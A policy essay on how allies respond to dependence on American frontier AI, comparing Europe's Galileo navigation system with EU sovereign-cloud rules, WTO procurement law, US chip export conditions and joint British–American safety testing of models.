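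Washington never cut Europe off from GPS. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004), a paper for a Washington think tank, puts the likelihood that it would have at "nil". Americans found Europe's explanation for building Galileo so hard to believe that they suspected a commercial motive. They were partly right, since Lembke's *The Politics of Galileo* describes a race for market share as well as for strategic independence. Jacques Chirac, then the French president, warned that without Galileo Europe would become an "American vassal". The case therefore supports the claim that a state can drive allies away without ever using its power, which is stronger than Farrell and Newman's claim. But it is hard to say how much of Galileo came from fear and how much from industrial ambition.

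Neither US concessions nor US pressure stopped Galileo. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of GPS six years before his own deadline, partly to weaken the case for rival systems. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministries that Galileo's planned signal could interfere with the one US forces would use. Europe approved the project three months later. Lewis thinks that appeals like Wolfowitz's often backfire because Europeans find them heavy-handed.

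Relations improved once Washington accepted that it could not stop Galileo. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their systems compatible. The Europeans protected the American military signal, the Americans adopted the European signal structure for future GPS satellites, and both agreed not to discriminate against each other's manufacturers. The competition may also have helped GPS. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* quotes an American who called Galileo "the best investment in GPS" because GPS had improved after years of stagnation.

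A substitute for frontier AI would be harder to build than Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. A navigation system does a fixed job, so a late one is still useful. Galileo's planners expected it to start in 2008, and it offered its first services in 2016, but European drivers lost little because they used GPS in the meantime. An AI model that arrived eight years late would be too outdated to replace frontier models.

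### What allies have done so far

European policy changed before the June order. In the Lawfare article *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Propp (2026), a former legal adviser at the US mission to the EU, traces the fear of a "kill switch" to February 2025. The Trump administration had put sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The officials lost access to Visa, Mastercard and Amazon, and Europeans worried that Washington could cut off cloud services too. Sceptics such as Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had resisted French plans for a more protective technology policy, but most had joined France by 2026. The Dutch government cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity in May.

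After the order, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Companies used the order in their advertising. The Japanese developer Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers abroad to run open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the order. Like Z.ai's release, it came too soon for anyone to have built it in response.

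The EU is making larger commitments to work with the United States, however. On 3 June, the day the European Commission proposed its cloud act, the EU also moved to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals against China. Under a trade understanding with Washington, the EU is expected to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that opposes most ownership tests. Allied governments are looking for a fallback but have not abandoned American suppliers. These commitments came before the order, so they cannot show whether it will change what Europe buys.

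### Does trade law forbid ownership rules?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers two agreements that limit nationality rules for services. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to nearly all WTO members. The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) binds a smaller group that includes the EU, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Rule | What it forbids | Does it apply to the EU's level 3? |
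|---|---|---|
| GATS, Article XVI | Limits on foreign shareholding in a sector the state has opened, unless it reserved the right to impose them | Not to ordinary government purchases |
| GATS, Article XVII | Worse treatment of foreign suppliers than of domestic ones in such a sector | Not to ordinary government purchases |
| GPA, Article IV | Worse treatment of other parties' suppliers, or of local firms because foreigners own them | Yes, for purchases the EU has put on its list |

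The French cloud label's cap of 39 per cent on non-EU shareholders is the kind of limit that Article XVI of GATS describes, and the EU has opened its market for computer services. ICLE argues that level 3, which excludes foreign-controlled providers, resembles the worse treatment of foreign providers that GATS forbids. But Article XIII exempts services that governments buy for their own purposes and not for commercial use. This exemption clearly covers a ministry that stores its files with a European provider, but it might not cover a city-owned transport company that uses a cloud service to sell tickets. If the Commission later extended the requirements to private banks and energy firms, the exemption would not cover their purchases, and ICLE's argument would be much stronger.

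The GPA is the more serious obstacle because it was written for government purchases. If an American company's EU subsidiary lost a hospital contract because of its parent, it could cite the GPA's ban on discrimination by ownership. The EU could reply that the agreement covers only listed purchases above certain values, and that it opens services only to suppliers whose own governments have opened the same services. Recognising trusted countries under Article 18 of the draft could cause a further dispute. If the Commission accepted Japanese providers and refused American ones, Washington could complain that the EU was treating one party to the agreement better than another.

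Both agreements have exceptions. The GPA lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security when it buys arms, or anything indispensable for national security or defence. Military contracts at level 4 fit this exception easily, but hospital records do not, so for those the EU would probably rely on the exception for public order and safety, which also appears in GATS. The draft act refers to "the preservation of public order", perhaps to fit that exception. To use it, the EU would have to show that the rule was necessary and not a disguised restriction on trade.

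Whether level 3 is necessary depends on the threat. Milder measures can protect secrecy, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. European ownership does not guarantee secrecy. An Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVH to hand over data stored in France because the company did business in Canada, and OVH has appealed. The EU has a stronger case for level 3 when the threat is interrupted service, because encryption cannot keep a service running if the provider's government orders the provider to stop. But European governments have similar powers. Propp notes that EU sanctions led an American cloud provider to suspend at least one customer outside the EU.

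The Commission's best defence against a charge of protectionism is that the strict levels would cover few public contracts. Propp reports the Commission's estimate that level 2 would apply to about 20 per cent of them and level 3 to less than 10 per cent. But the Commission also aims to double European providers' market share, and a complainant could quote that aim as proof of protectionism. OVH has estimated that European providers need 15 per cent of public procurement closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size, and levels 3 and 4 together would reserve less than that.

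Critics also point to other countries' standards for government cloud services. CMS, a law firm that wants the EU to rely on security controls, compared those of the United States, Singapore, Australia and Britain and found that none excludes a provider because of its country of origin. Propp adds that foreign companies can qualify for the highest level of the American scheme, FedRAMP. The comparison counts against the claim that nationality rules are necessary, although the standards mainly test security and would not stop a foreign sanctions order.

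Even a clear breach of WTO rules might have few consequences. The WTO's appeal body has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks appointments, so the losing side can appeal and leave the case unresolved. A WTO panel recently found that American tax credits favouring domestic solar and wind components were prohibited subsidies, and told the United States to withdraw them by 1 October 2026. The US Trade Representative's office attacked the ruling, according to PV Tech's *US defends IRA domestic content bonus after China scores WTO win*. That would make it awkward for the United States to demand that the EU obey a panel.

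### American objections outside the courtroom

The United States relies more on its own annual list of foreign trade barriers. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, points out in *The Global Battle for Data Control* that the 2026 edition was the first to use the term "sovereign cloud". References to cloud and data rules rose by about half in a year. The list now includes France's label and a Canadian proposal to keep government data away from providers subject to foreign laws. It does not mention the CLOUD Act, the reason for many of these rules. Geist objects that the list puts Canada's open procurement process next to China's ban on foreign cloud providers.

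The 2026 list also includes Japan's subsidies for sovereign AI clouds, although they do not prevent American companies from selling in Japan. A government that chooses subsidies to avoid a dispute with Washington may therefore face one anyway.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said on 3 December that his office should take the list to other governments and tell them, "Fix this or I'm going to take an enforcement action", which means tariffs (ETV Bharat's *India, Others Concerned About Low-Cost Chinese Inputs Routed Through Third Countries* (2026)). Tariffs would hit exports that have nothing to do with cloud computing, so car makers and farmers would be hurt by a hospital's choice of cloud provider. So far this is mostly a threat. Propp wrote in June that the administration had not retaliated against EU fines on Apple, Meta and X, and that Commerce officials had quietly raised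 the cloud act with European counterparts. Industry groups from Japan, Canada and Australia have also objected to the act, and those countries' governments are among the ones Europe would most want to recognise.

### Between openness and national ownership

The Commission's draft would recognise a country after examining its legal powers. ICLE would instead examine whether the home government is likely to turn a provider against Europe and whether the provider could resist in court. Under its approach, providers from allied countries would meet the same technical standards as European ones. ICLE argues that a vetted engineer from an allied country is safer than an unvetted EU citizen. Judging behaviour makes sense in principle, since nearly every capable state can demand data, but an ally's behaviour can change. The June order came from the EU's main ally, and officials can read a statute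 more reliably than they can predict the next government's intentions.

The United States uses access to its chips to set terms for other countries. The United Arab Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on work with China in return for its large AI campus. American licences for chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia also reportedly require a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended this approach to other countries. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval, while operators of medium-sized installations would have had to allow American inspectors on site. A buyer that put 200,000 or more in one country would have needed security assurances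 between governments and an investment in the United States. Commerce withdrew the draft in March.

At $40 billion a gigawatt, the Emirates' planned five-gigawatt campus would cost $200 billion, and matching it in full with investment in the United States would take another $200 billion. The Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Matching doubles the cash an investor needs but not its loss, because the second investment also earns money. Matching would also let American officials freeze assets in Texas if the Emirates broke its promises, but would give the Emirates no similar hold over the United States.

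Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, as governments already do for energy and defence supplies. Each agreement would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. They suggest adding such guarantees to the packages of chips, cloud services and models that Washington promotes abroad. They also want developers to keep access open for allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure when everyone else loses it.

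The weak point of any such treaty is its security exception. The United States would be unlikely to sign without one, and the exception would first be used for an order like the one in June. A promise is more believable if breaking it hurts whoever made it, so ICLE wants enough computing power in Europe, under European law, that a cut-off would hurt both sides. But the June order was already expensive for an American company and its domestic customers, and Lutnick still issued it, although he withdrew it after 18 days. Mutual dependence may therefore shorten a cut-off without preventing it.

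A supplier's promise is more convincing if the supplier gives up the means to break it. In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature that degraded the civilian signal. The equivalent for AI would be to let an ally hold a licensed copy of the weights on its own chips, with updates guaranteed for a period. Developers and American officials both have reasons to refuse, so allies are more likely to get a clause promising consultation than a copy of the weights.

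States can also own a system jointly, as EU members do with Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooled regional capacity, citing Europe's shared supercomputers and an Emirati-financed supercomputer in India that uses American chips. The Commission's draft act would create a voluntary "EuroCloud Federation", in which public administrations could share data centres and cloud services for limited fees, according to Agence Europe.

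Ten states that each paid $400 million could buy one 100,000-chip cluster. Each could then use the whole cluster for about five weeks a year, which would allow training runs that none of them could afford alone. The arrangement would work less well as a fallback, because a cut-off would probably affect all ten at once and they would all want the chips at the same time, so they would need to agree in advance on who goes first.

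Countries that jointly own an AI model would have to choose their partners. The foreign partners in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, included China, which expressed interest in the encrypted signal intended for security services. Lewis reported American fears that China would use what it learned to advance its own satellite programme. A jointly owned AI model would spread know-how faster, because every partner's engineers would see how the others train models.

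### What national control does to joint safety work

The British and American governments still work closely together on testing models, even though Washington's June order cut off British companies. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and 23 days after Washington lifted the order. The comparison included leading American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

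But a Chinese model is the easiest case for joint British and American testing. Neither government owned it, both had reason to fear it, and bad results embarrassed neither. Testing an American model that Washington regards as a strategic asset is harder. The June order required a licence for any foreign person, so its wording covered British government testers as well as customers. A British institute would have needed Washington's permission to check whether the reported jailbreak was as dangerous as American officials believed.

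Secrecy about model tests could do lasting damage to alliances. The National Security Agency classifies its tests of new models, and American officials help choose which partners receive those models before release. ICLE notes that Europe has no guarantee of being included. Britain may see the test results because of its close intelligence ties with the United States, but most states that depend on American models would have to trust a summary. Farrell and Newman describe a similar arrangement in surveillance, where European allies relied heavily on America's willingness to share what it collected.

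Nationality rules would also affect AI developers' own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. The June order at first barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two best models, including any employees working on those models' safeguards.

States can share some safety work, such as descriptions of tests or of how to isolate a model during testing, without revealing much about anyone's weights. A finding that a particular model can break into a certain kind of system is more sensitive, because attackers could learn from it where to look. Woodward and Rogoyski propose protected channels for information about attackers' methods, and legal protection for developers who disclose incidents. Much of what the public knows about AI-run espionage comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report on a campaign against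 about 30 organisations. A developer under government control might have had to keep that report secret, although a government could also force a reluctant company to publish.

Domestic models can help safety research. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, with release planned for late 2026. British researchers will be able to examine its weights and run any test without asking a foreign company. They could use it to develop methods and offer those to the Americans, as Europe offered its signal design in the Galileo talks. They will still need access to American systems to learn what frontier models can do.

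The Galileo settlement included a classified working group on how to keep the signals from hostile users, so the United States and Europe continued to discuss security after Europe stopped depending on GPS. They had a strong reason to, because each system could interfere with the other. AI developers in different countries have a weaker reason, because one country's model does not interfere with another's. Their shared interest is in preventing accidents and attacks that cross borders, but governments may not act on it until a serious one has happened.
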